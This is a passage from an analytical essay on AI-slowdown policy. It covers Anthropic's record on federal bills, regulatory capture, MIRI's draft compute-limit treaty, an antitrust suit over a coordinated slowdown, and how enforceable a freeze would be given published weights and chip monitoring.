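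The sharpest complaint is about Anthropic's record on federal legislation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe, which is close to the opposite of what Amodei proposes. Amodei has promised to make his principles a top priority, and a simple test of that promise is whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains them.

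### Capture, lost benefits and concentrated power

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that case-by-case approval could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor officials can reliably judge how dangerous a model will become, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

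A freeze could also favour OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could train a new general-purpose model with more than 10²⁴ operations, but these companies could go on selling models that took far more. While the treaty lasted, newcomers could not catch up and customers would have only a handful of suppliers. A government could limit prices or require companies to license their models, but the draft includes neither measure.

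The larger worry is that governments could abuse their powers under the treaty. The treaty would give two of them a veto over how the rest of the world develops AI, along with registers of chips and records of where researchers work. Scher and colleagues concede this risk, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This reply is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who expect it late or never would see the treaty as guaranteeing more surveillance to protect against something that might not happen.

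The benefits lost also depend on how long the freeze lasts. If a pause delays a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year by six months, about 50,000 people die who would have lived. With a 20-year delay, two million would die. Those deaths would be worth accepting to prevent human extinction, but only if the freeze reduced that risk. Supporters of a long freeze therefore need better evidence that it would work than supporters of a short one.

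### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's AI company and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of slowing down illegally. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that subscribers would therefore get less for their money.

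Amodei published his call to slow down that day, and the three other executives publicly endorsed it. Endorsing an essay is not obviously the same as making a deal, and Google released four new models that autumn. But Amodei had seen the legal risk himself, and in the essay he asked the government for "a narrow waiver" to let companies discuss certain safety matters. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

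The plaintiffs' lead lawyer warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. A law that set the same limits for every company would meet his objection to companies deciding this among themselves, because they would no longer need to agree on limits. Even if the suit fails, fear of another may discourage companies from coordinating a pause, which is a practical argument for legislation.

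### From existing models to future ones

The irreversibility argument starts from the fact that nobody can withdraw existing AI. Scher and colleagues mostly accept this. They count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded their proposed upper limit by mid-2025, and write that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using" those with published weights. They still think governments can prevent more capable models, because a frontier training run requires a building full of chips.

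By the same calculation used for 16 H100s, a developer would need about 11,700 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Intelligence services can probably find a cluster of roughly that size. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same capability would need about 3,900 chips after one year and 1,300 after two, when intelligence services would be much less certain to find them. On this evidence, a freeze is possible, but it gets harder each year that research continues, even if nobody publishes more weights.

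Existing weights make a freeze harder to enforce, because someone can improve a published model without training a new one. The treaty would prohibit further training above 10²³ operations, but 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that in 73 days. It would not restrict better prompts or better software for agents, so people would keep getting more out of the models they already had, and some of those models might become dangerous. This is a reason to expect an incomplete freeze, but it could still hold back systems that need a hundred or a thousand times as much training.

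Controlling chips would even let governments take back part of what developers have released. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s also caps memory at 1,280 GB. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model discussed above, needs about 1,400 GB even when compressed, so anyone running it at a useful speed would need a monitored facility. The limit would not stop people from running smaller models, or from running a large one slowly from ordinary computer memory.

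Copied weights are therefore a poor reason to call a freeze impossible. A better reason is that the American and Chinese governments would have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres, and neither has offered to. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. MIRI's draft describes six stages through which a treaty might develop. It lists secure communication channels in the second stage and negotiations over training limits only in the third.
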